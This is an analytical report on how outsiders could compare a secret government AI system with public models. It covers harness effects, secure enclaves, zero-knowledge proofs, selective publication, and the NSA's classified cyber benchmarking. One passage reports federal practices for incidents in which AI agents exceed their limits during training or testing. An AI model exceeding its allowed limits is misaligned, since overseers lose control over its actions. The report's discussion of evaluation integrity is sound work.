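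### Separating the model from the harness

Testers can find out how much of a lead comes from the model by running each model in each harness. Suppose they get these invented scores:

| | Public harness | Government harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public model | 20% | 55% |
| Government model | 25% | 70% |

The government's complete system scores 70% and the public one 20%, a lead of 50 points. If the testers start with the public system and replace the model first, the score rises to 25%, so the model adds 5 points and the government harness adds the other 45. If they replace the harness first, the score rises to 55%, so the harness adds 35 points and the government model adds the other 15.

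The model therefore explains either 5 or 15 of the 50 points, depending on the order. Neither answer is wrong. The government model would lead by 5 points if both sides had to use the public harness, and by 15 if public users built a harness as good as the government's. The difference between the two answers is the interaction between model and harness:

70 − 55 − 25 + 20 = 10 points

The government harness raises the government model's score by 10 points more than it raises the public model's, perhaps because the agency designed its model and harness together. A tester who wants a single figure for each can average the two orders, which attributes 10 points to the model and 40 to the harness. But this hides the interaction, which Zhang et al. and Wang et al. both recommend reporting separately.

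Many studies report the share of variation a factor explains, which is different from its share of the gap. Here the model explains only about 6% of the variation among the four scores, but 10% to 30% of the government's lead. The percentages differ because calculating the share of variation involves squaring each effect, which makes small effects look even smaller relative to large ones.

Chance can also strongly affect the results of small experiments. With 100 independent tasks for each of the four combinations, the margin of error on the 5-point difference would be about 12 points either way, so the government model might not be better in the public harness. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 630 tasks per combination, or somewhat fewer if they used the same tasks for all four.

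Each difference tested at two settings doubles the number of combinations to run, so the eight differences in the first table would require 256. In practice, testers would have to fix most of the settings and vary the few that seem most likely to matter, such as the harness and the safeguards.

### Equal conditions or each system at its best?

Researchers disagree about whether to test models under identical conditions or let each one use the setup that suits it. ARC Prize designed its official test around identical conditions. *ARC-AGI-3* compares the model to a person who walks into a testing center with no preparation, and argues that a score shouldn't reward the human intelligence that went into a specially built harness.

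OpenAI objects that identical test conditions can affect models unequally. It trains its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, so a harness that discards the reasoning handicaps them more than it would a model trained differently. OpenAI recommends the settings that its own products use. It has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is sound, and François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted much of it. According to The Decoder, he said that harnesses built for the benchmark remain off limits but general settings available to every customer are acceptable. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, and considers it tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

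METR has faced similar criticism. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 came from the harnesses Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR should test models in them. When METR (2026) compared both with its own simpler harnesses, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, neither raised the models' time horizons. The choice between the two approaches may therefore matter a lot on one test and very little on another.

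A test under equal conditions is the right way to find out whether a government has built a better model. The result applies only to the harness the testers chose, so Zhang and colleagues accept either a single disclosed harness or a grid like the one above. A test of each system at its best shows what the government can do that the public can't, whatever the reason. That matters more to someone defending a network, because an attacker will use the best setup available.

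A claim of a qualitative lead needs the second kind of test, at least on the public side, because "cannot do at any practical budget" refers to the best result a well-funded public user could get. In the invented example, an agency that reported 70% against 20% would be comparing its own best system with a public model in a poor harness. If a company could build an equivalent harness at a reasonable cost, the fair public score would be 55%. Testing under equal conditions could then show how much of the remaining 15-point gap comes from the model.

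Testing each system at its best can also hide a difference between models. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its software, compared with an official score of 30.16%. GPT-6 Astra's official score is about twice Opus 5's. But if the claim is right and the games were equally difficult, the test is saturated and can't distinguish the two models at their best.

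## How can a secret system and a public one take the same test?

To compare a classified system with a public one, a tester has to give both the same questions, but almost nobody has access to both. The public can't log in to a classified network, and an agency may refuse to send secret questions to a company's servers. The four main ways to solve this problem differ in who sees the questions, who learns the results, and who holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which anyone would need to copy it).

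| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who holds the weights | Who sees the full results | What can leak | Whom outsiders must trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public test carried inside | Anyone, or the test's owner and the agency if it is private | Each owner | The agency | Private questions | The agency |
| Public model brought inside | The agency | The agency holds both | The agency | The company's weights | The agency, for both systems |
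| Cleared third party | The testers | Each owner | The testers and the agency | Whatever the testers learn | The testers, and the agency that reviews their report |
| Technical proof | The tester, or anyone if the test is public | Each owner | Whoever the two sides choose | Details of the model's design | A chipmaker and cloud provider, or mathematics and code |

### Carrying a public test into the classified network

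In the simplest arrangement, an agency copies a public test onto its own network, along with the grading software and, ideally, the harness that outside testers used. It runs its system on the test, checks that the score is safe to release, and compares that score with the published scores of public models. The shared questions can also serve as anchor items.

Questions in plain text are easy to move. A cyber range such as AISI's The Last Ones is much harder, because the agency has to rebuild the simulated network. It also has to inspect outside software before installing it, since it could contain malicious code. If staff change the software to get it running, they may also change how hard the test is.

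Some of the best tests have private questions. ARC Prize, for example, would have to hand its private ARC-AGI-3 games to the agency and could not check afterwards whether the agency had trained a system on them.

Outsiders receive a score and have to trust the agency's account of how it was produced, including which system took the test, how many attempts it had and whether staff helped.

### Bringing a public model inside

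An agency can instead write a secret test and run both systems on it on a classified network. If the public model is open-weight, the agency can download it without the developer knowing. If the model is closed, the company has to install a copy on the network, as Microsoft did with GPT-4. The agency can then keep the company from seeing the questions and answers, but the company has to trust the agency with its weights. The classified process that the US government ordered for testing AI models also relies on secret tests.

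In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, began testing a public model this way, checking whether Claude 3 Sonnet would give away dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The test did not compare Claude with a government system.

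Sharing the results of such a test is harder than running it. Anthropic and the NNSA had this problem when they built a filter to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The NNSA had to keep some information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they checked the filter on artificial examples. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they used more than 300, and that the NNSA confirmed whether the filter had labeled them correctly.

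An agency could publish substitutes for its secret questions and let outsiders run public models on them. But outsiders couldn't check that the substitutes were as hard as the originals, and a small difference in difficulty could create or hide a lead.

The agency also controls both sides of the comparison, so outsiders have to trust that it reports the results honestly and that it tried hard to get good results from the public model.

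### Contamination in both directions

Public test questions can accidentally end up in a secret system's training data, because developers collect huge amounts of text from the web. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. It also cites evidence that leaks inflate larger models' scores more. A secret system larger than any public model could therefore gain the most from the same leaked questions.

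Suppose two systems can each solve 40% of a test without having seen the answers, but one has memorized the answers to 20% of the questions. It will score 52%, because it gets that 20% from memory and solves 40% of the remaining 80%. If that system belongs to the government, the government appears to have a 12-point lead. If it is the public model, memorization could hide a real government lead of the same size. Testers can look for this by giving both systems newly written questions of similar difficulty and seeing which score falls.

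Testing a closed model through its API can also leak secret questions, because the company receives them as readable text. The company can promise not to store the questions, and a contract can forbid training on them, but Trask and colleagues warn that they could still reach later training runs by accident. A commercial tester would then have to write new questions. The harm to an agency could be much greater, because a question about a particular weapon or foreign network may reveal what the agency knows, even if the company never trains on it.

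### A cleared third party

An independent tester with security clearances could choose the questions, run both systems under the same conditions and grade the answers. The agency would then remove classified details from the report before the tester published it. This arrangement best protects against getting more out of one system than the other, because the people who set up both have no stake in the result.

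Secret questions are still a problem. The testers can't send them to a company's ordinary servers, so they need a copy of the public model on the classified network. They also learn sensitive things about both systems, and they will still know them after the test ends.

Competing AI companies already accept a common tester. CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls the first of their kind. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how Britain's AISI works with the same two companies on the security of their models. But both testers are government bodies, so a person who suspects the government of hiding a lead has some reason to doubt what they report.

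A private tester would be more independent, though perhaps not enough. It would depend on the government for clearances and access, and the agency would review its report. The two sides could agree in advance that the agency may delete secret details but may not choose which tests the report covers, and that the tester may say publicly if the agency blocks the report.

### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

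Technical proofs replace some of this trust in people with trust in hardware or mathematics. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory is encrypted by the chip. The company that owns the computer can switch the enclave off but should not be able to read its contents.

Nobody should send secrets to an enclave without knowing what software it runs. Remote attestation lets a user check from a distance. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, it works roughly like this:

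1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip makes a signing key, and publishes a certificate that vouches for it.
2. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number that the user has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old report.
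4. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software they have inspected. They send encrypted data only if everything matches.

In a double-blind test, the model's owner and the tester both make these checks. The owner then sends the weights, and the tester sends the questions. The enclave runs only code that both have approved and releases only the result they agreed to share.

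In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single Nvidia H100, a data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. OpenMined, which wrote the software that coordinated the test, reported in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither tester could see the weights and that Google could not see their prompts or the model's responses.

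In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe an earlier trial that used no real secrets. In 2024, Anthropic, AISI and OpenMined ran the small public model GPT-2 on five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, but moving the files, computing and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that. Trask, Messing and colleagues still consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle, since working inside an enclave slows the chip by less than 5%.

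The Gemini trial required more trust in Google than the general design does. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chipmaker don't collude, but here the cloud provider also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and the testers could not inspect all of Google's proprietary code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. A government system might raise greater doubts, because a government may be able to put legal or secret pressure on a chipmaker.

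Faulty software can also undermine a sound chip. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in an enclave system, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after taking the fingerprint of its software. A malicious insider could have used those files to load harmful code without changing the fingerprint.

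Enclaves also limit the size of the model that can be tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights in an enclave that had no graphics chip. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip, and it produced fewer than two tokens a second instead of 202. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. An agency that had to compress its system to fit an enclave could therefore prove a score that understated what the system can do. Newer enclaves that include graphics chips avoid most of the slowdown, but the Gemini trial used only one such chip, and the largest models need many.

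An agency would probably not send its best weights to a commercial cloud. It could run an enclave in its own classified data center and publish only the score and the signed report, which outsiders could check without entering the building. Those outsiders would have to trust that the chip is secure even against an owner with unlimited physical access to it, and Schnabl and colleagues list several known attacks on such hardware. The US government has begun work on related methods. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to study confidential testing with OpenMined, and NIST's *Announcement* (2026) names national security as one reason that data, models or tests may have to stay secret.

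### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

An agency can make a cryptographic commitment to a model by publishing a hash of its weights. Outsiders can't work out the weights from the hash, and if the agency later swapped in another model, the new model's hash wouldn't match the published one.

A commitment can rule out memorized answers even without a proof. If the agency commits to its system on Monday and testers write the questions on Tuesday, the system cannot have trained on them. The commitment would also have to cover any documents the system can look up, and the test would have to run without internet access.

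A zero-knowledge proof can then show that the committed model produced a particular answer to a particular question, without revealing the weights. The owner's computer turns each calculation in the model into a mathematical condition and produces a file that it almost certainly couldn't produce if any condition failed. Other people can check the file without trusting a chipmaker, but they do have to trust the mathematics and the software.

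*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to test scores. It uses zkSNARKs, short zero-knowledge proofs that a checker can verify without exchanging messages with the owner. The models were small, and a language model needed a separate proof for every token it generated. The paper also shows how to combine the proofs so that the owner reveals an overall accuracy score but not the individual answers, which would be useful to an agency that wants to keep those answers secret.

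Provers have since become much faster. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handled about 110 tokens a second on one H100 when Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights. Each proof covers a 1,024-token request, is about 19 megabytes in size and takes about 17 seconds to check. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

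FlashProve still uses roughly 70 to 95 times as much graphics-chip time as running the model normally. It couldn't prove an attempt at The Last Ones, because it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and the attack requires far more. Even without that limit, one H100 proving 110 tokens a second would need about ten and a half days to prove the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one attempt. Infobae adds that FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights. An agency whose advantage was a new architecture would have good reason to refuse to use it.

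*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that accepts up to 16,384 tokens and has produced proofs for answers from models with about 32 billion weights. A 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models.

Both systems prove answers from a modified version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. For one model, Solberg found that this version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The modified versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The change may therefore matter little on short questions, but in a long task there are many points where a different token could change what the model does next.

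Some checks need less computation but reveal more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the owner commits to a record of the model's calculations and reveals only a sample for checking. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system on a model with 7 billion weights. The sample includes some of the model's weights, so an agency would reveal a small part of its system with every check.

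### What a valid proof leaves open

If a test is saturated or its answer key is wrong, even a mathematically perfect proof that a system scored 97% doesn't help show whether that system is ahead.

The proof also cannot show that the agency submitted its best system. South and colleagues describe their proofs as evidence that a model with the claimed score exists, so the score is a minimum for what the agency has. That may be enough to establish a lead if testers have also made a serious effort to get the same score from public models. It cannot rule out a lead, because the agency could submit last year's model and withhold a better one.

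The agency might also test one version and use another. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proof of which version is running as feasible and commercially useful. Outsiders would need such proofs from a classified system's everyday use, and the agency would have little reason to provide them.

Proofs of a model's answers also leave out most of the harness, the software around the model. When a system searches databases, runs code and calls other models, much of that happens outside the calculation that FlashProve or Sable proves. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes committing to the harness as well as the model. That would stop an agency from changing the harness after the test, but wouldn't show whether the harness was good. A proof wouldn't reveal poor elicitation either. If an agency ran a public model badly and got a low score, the proof would still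 be valid.

### Publishing only the best result

An agency can mislead people without making a single false statement. Suppose it has no lead at all but runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant lead by luck. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The agency therefore has about a 64% chance of getting a result it could publish as evidence of a lead. With five tests the chance would be about 23%, and with 100 it would be over 99%. Real tests overlap in the skills they measure, which usually makes these chances somewhat smaller.

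A reader who knew there had been 20 tests could require each result to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, which would bring the overall chance of a false lead back to about 5%. But a reader who sees one published result and doesn't know about the other 19 can't make that correction.

The same problem arises when an agency tests many versions of a system and reports the best score. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that one leading AI company tried 27 private versions of a model on the public ranking Chatbot Arena and published the best. Suppose 27 equally good versions each took a 400-question test and could solve half of such questions. If their errors were independent, the best score would be about five percentage points too high on average.

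Selective publication can also hide a lead. An agency that wants to seem ordinary can publish its results on saturated tests and withhold its results on hard ones. Outsiders may not know whether an agency wants to look advanced, to frighten a rival or justify its budget, or to look ordinary, to keep a useful ability secret.

### Registering tests in advance

The usual remedy is to register a test before running it. The agency would write down the questions (or how they will be chosen), the systems, the budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. CAISI did something similar when it chose its nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results.

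An agency may object that even a list of tests reveals what it cares about. It can instead publish a hash of the list combined with a long random number, which prevents an opponent from hashing likely lists until one matches. Cleared overseers, such as members of a congressional intelligence committee, could later check the list against the published hash. Schnabl and colleagues propose a public log that holds hashes of the model, the test and its data alongside the result, and an agency could adapt it for this purpose.

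Registration works only if outsiders can count the registrations. If an agency registered 20 tests and opened only one, everyone could see that 19 were missing. The agency could still try the tests privately first and register only those its system does well on. Testers can make this harder by writing the questions after the agency has registered, so it can't rehearse them.

### Publishing coarse results

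An agency could also reveal less by publishing one of four results instead of a score: behind the public frontier, about level with it, ahead of it, or past a threshold that the two sides had defined beforehand. A score on a 100-question test can take 101 values, so an opponent would learn less about the system from the four-way result. The public would still learn whether the system had a qualitative lead.

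A security official could object that publishing even "ahead in cyber" would warn opponents, who may then replace vulnerable equipment or spend more on their own AI. Publishing the result a year late would reduce the harm, but public models catch up in months, so the lead might no longer exist by then.

If the agency withholds results only when it is ahead, readers can infer a lead from any missing result. It can make that inference less certain by also withholding some ordinary results at random. Suppose it has a lead in one category out of ten, and withholds that result along with half of the others. A reader who sees that a result was withheld can then infer only an 18% chance of a lead in that category. The drawback is that the public also loses half of the ordinary results.

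Some test categories may be too sensitive to name. If an agency had a system that could break a widely used cipher, the existence of a codebreaking test might itself be secret, and a public report could not safely show that a category had been left out. Overseers with security clearances could see the result, but the public would have to rely on their word.

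## What does the NSA's classified benchmarking measure?

In June 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), to create a secret test for AI models. The test measures "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning roughly how useful a model would be to a hacker. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks to examine it before wider release. The order doesn't call for agencies to test their own systems. A result could therefore show that a company's model is dangerous, but showing that the government has a better one would take further tests.

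### What the order requires

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days, until August 1, to develop the secret test and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The departments are the Treasury, the War Department (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). All three share responsibility for the test under the order, although Breaking Defense (2026) describes it as the NSA's task alone.

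The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" or name any task that a model must attempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model either. Both definitions depend on the classified process.

The order is also unclear about what the NSA's director decides. It directs the departments to assess models, determine the threshold and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director, in consultation with other officials. Taken literally, this means the director sets the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the director also decides which models meet it, while the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes a power to decide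 when to share assessments. The part of the order about individual models states only that developers can ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies.

Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model well before the public does, though news reports often describe the window as 30 days before release. If a company plans to give a model to its partners on October 1 and to the public on December 1, the government could have it from September 1, three months before the public but still after the company itself.

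An agency with access to a model for testing might not be allowed to use it in its work, because the order makes access subject to rules on confidentiality, security and use. The order also doesn't guarantee that the government will be the only outsider with the model. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing to obtain the framework, describes the arrangement as "exclusive access" in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), but that phrase isn't in the order.

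Section 3 says that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but the government can still use other powers. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive imposing export controls. According to Protect Democracy, this led to a worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. A developer may therefore reasonably question how voluntary the framework is.

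### What the government has disclosed

On August 3, an unnamed White House official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official wouldn't describe its contents. The order classifies the testing process but not the framework, and the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In the remarks Axios quoted, the official didn't say whether the classified tests were ready.

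The next day, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Unnamed sources told Axios that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log their access. Officials from several offices would take part, which makes it harder to tell how much the NSA's director decides alone.

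On August 27, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One notes that his comments didn't establish that companies had begun supplying models through the new program. He also didn't say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. "Access" could mean logging in to a company's service, receiving a model to test the defenses of classified networks, or running a copy on a government network. Only the last would clearly make the model a classified government system.

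On August 7, Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It sued all four on September 1. The NSA isn't a defendant. In its complaint, the group asks for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the rules for granting access. It states that it isn't seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so even a complete victory would leave the test questions and scores secret.

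The government soon released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the framework was still unpublished on October 13.

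Later announcements concerned other kinds of oversight. On October 16, the NSA, CISA and NIST published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits during training or testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise developers to work with independent auditors and evaluators. In December, six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those auditors will examine the companies, so their work won't show how an agency's own system compares with a public one.

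The agencies also published a conclusion about the companies' discoveries in cryptography without the evidence behind it. In their December 2 statement, they said they had assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the agencies didn't name the affected systems. They may also publish results from the classified benchmarks without the evidence, if they publish any.

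### What it would take to show a government lead

Section 3 refers to "AI models" without limiting the tests to commercial ones, so the NSA could run a government system on them without a new order. To turn the process into a comparison with the public frontier, the agencies would have to:

- test the government's own system and the best public models on the same tasks, at about the same time;
- give each a good harness and the same practical budget, with the public models' safeguards off;
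- include tasks well above the threshold;
- let someone outside the agency check the results, and publish at least whether the government system was ahead.

The public side of the comparison should include open-weight models, although the voluntary framework reportedly leaves them out. The NSA can download those models without permission, but it would need a company's help with the best closed models.

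If the government system were a copy of a commercial model, the comparison would mainly measure the agency's harness and any further training. A system that outperformed every public model might still be behind the best models that companies have not yet released. The framework gives the agencies access to some models before release, which might help them test for this.

Even a complete comparison would cover only cyber work, so it wouldn't reveal a lead in translating intercepted calls or judging a foreign leader's intentions. It might also miss a lead in codebreaking, because the order doesn't specify whether codebreaking counts as a cyber capability.

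### What a pass or fail leaves out

The order doesn't require the agencies to publish any result. If they named the covered models, outsiders would learn which ones passed the threshold but not by how much. Suppose a model passes if it completes at least 50 of 100 tasks. A public model that completes 55 and a government system that completes 95 would both pass, so the result would hide the government system's large lead. If the public model completed 49 and the government system 51, only the government system would pass, and a reader could easily mistake a two-task difference for a qualitative lead.

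Luck alone could produce that split. Two identical systems that each have a 50% chance of success on every task would get opposite results about half the time, assuming the tasks are independent.

Publishing full scores might not help much if the NSA designed the test only to separate models above the threshold from those below it. Such a test works best when most of its tasks are about as hard as the threshold requires. Two systems far above the threshold would then both score close to 100%, even if one was well ahead of the other.

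A fail is just as hard to interpret if the test conditions are unknown. The model may have refused the task, run in a poor harness or had too few attempts. It may also have been an early version, as AISI's first copy of Mythos Preview was. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible, possibly for this reason.

A model may be missing from a list of covered models because it failed, because its developer declined to take part, or because the agencies kept the result secret. The standard for passing could also change. If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best current model, a model that qualified in August might fall short a year later without becoming less capable.

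### Should the tests be secret?

Developers can train on published test questions, which makes scores less reliable. Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale AI, argues that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale AI builds tests with NIST, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but leaked questions have distorted public benchmarks before.

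Benchmark questions can also reveal what an agency is looking for, such as a way into a particular make of router. If the threshold were published, a developer who wanted to avoid review could try to score just below it.

The strongest objection to classified benchmarking is that nobody outside the agencies can find their mistakes. Even capable people could easily write a secret test that contains errors, since both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified contained them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the problem is worse because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it.

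CAISI might have provided a public check, but the letter on Senator Budd's website cites reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI and AISI still published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that summer, so any such instruction evidently didn't cover everything. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using "Super Intelligence", its new official term for AI. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* argues that this center should lead the evaluations instead of the NSA.

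Developers also object that they can't follow rules they haven't seen. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the criteria won't go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. Companies that didn't attend the August briefing may stay out because they know too little about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote on X that a company that declines to hand over a model can still be given the label, which comes from a benchmark "you can't see or contest". In practice, this applies mainly to models the NSA can already access, since it would need a developer's help to test an unreleased one.

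In August, the Daily Signal reported that Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the program works. The distinction is sensible, because knowing who decides or how to appeal wouldn't help a developer train a model to the benchmark. Supporters of the secrecy have also argued that the framework is still changing, which may justify publishing a provisional version but is a weak reason to publish nothing.

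Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. Governments can also publish scores without publishing the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST's center. Scale AI says it kept the data from developers, but it disclosed the number of questions, the subjects and the results, including about 67% accuracy for the best models. The NSA might have to disclose less, but it could still report how many tasks a system attempted and how many it completed.

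### Adding an outside assessor

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed two changes in October 2026. The first would have the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from research centers that work for the government under contract, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centers have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves commercial cloud services.

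The second proposal is for NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on what an organization does. The criteria would help outsiders judge how many companies might share the government's early access to a model, but they wouldn't measure any system's ability.

An assessor could catch a faulty question or an unfair test setup without making the questions public. The federation acknowledges that this would take more time and resources, which could be a problem when the government has at most 30 days with a model. Its proposal covers only developers' models. The same centers could also test a government system, and they would come close to being the cleared third party that a fair comparison needs. They have no stake in whether a company's model counts as covered, but they depend on the Defense Department for their contracts, so they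 would be less independent when testing one of the department's own systems.

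## What can outsiders infer without any test scores?

Some people argue that no government could hide a leading AI system, because training one takes too many chips and too much electricity. Evidence about chips and electricity mainly concerns models that a government trains from scratch. Others reply that spy agencies have hidden large leads before, especially in cryptography, where history shows how long a secret discovery can stay ahead of public research and how outsiders eventually learn of it.

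### What a secret training run would need

Developers measure a training run by the number of calculations it takes. As of July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was the one that produced xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The number of chips needed for a run of that size is:

chips = total operations / (useful operations per second per chip × seconds)

Suppose the government uses Nvidia's H100 chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, give a peak speed of 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second for xAI's Colossus, a supercomputer with 200,000 chips of this generation. That is about 10¹⁵ per chip. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other, so Pilz and colleagues assume that they reach 40% of their peak speed. That leaves 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip completes about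 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, and the run needs:

5 × 10²⁶ / 3.1 × 10²¹ ≈ 160,000 chips

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says a whole data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips are rated for, which gives about 225 megawatts (MW) for this run. Colossus needs 300 MW for its 200,000 chips, and at that rate this run would need 240 MW. Either figure is roughly what 200,000 American homes use. The hardware would cost around $5.6 billion at the price Pilz and colleagues estimate for Colossus.

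These assumptions may be slightly pessimistic. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, while 160,000 chips running for 90 days would use about 346 million. If the run needed only 246 million, 114,000 chips and 160 MW would be enough to finish it in the same 90 days. Epoch AI made both estimates of Grok 4's size, so this isn't an independent check.

The answer depends much more on the length of the run, and the numerical format also matters. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says most frontier training runs probably use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed above.

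| Length of run | Chips, 16-bit | Site power, 16-bit | Chips, 8-bit | Site power, 8-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 160,000 | 225 MW | 80,000 | 113 MW |
| 180 days | 80,000 | 113 MW | 40,000 | 56 MW |
| 365 days | 40,000 | 55 MW | 20,000 | 28 MW |

An agency could make its training site much harder to notice by training slowly. But if public models keep improving, a model that takes a year to train may be out of date by the time it is finished.

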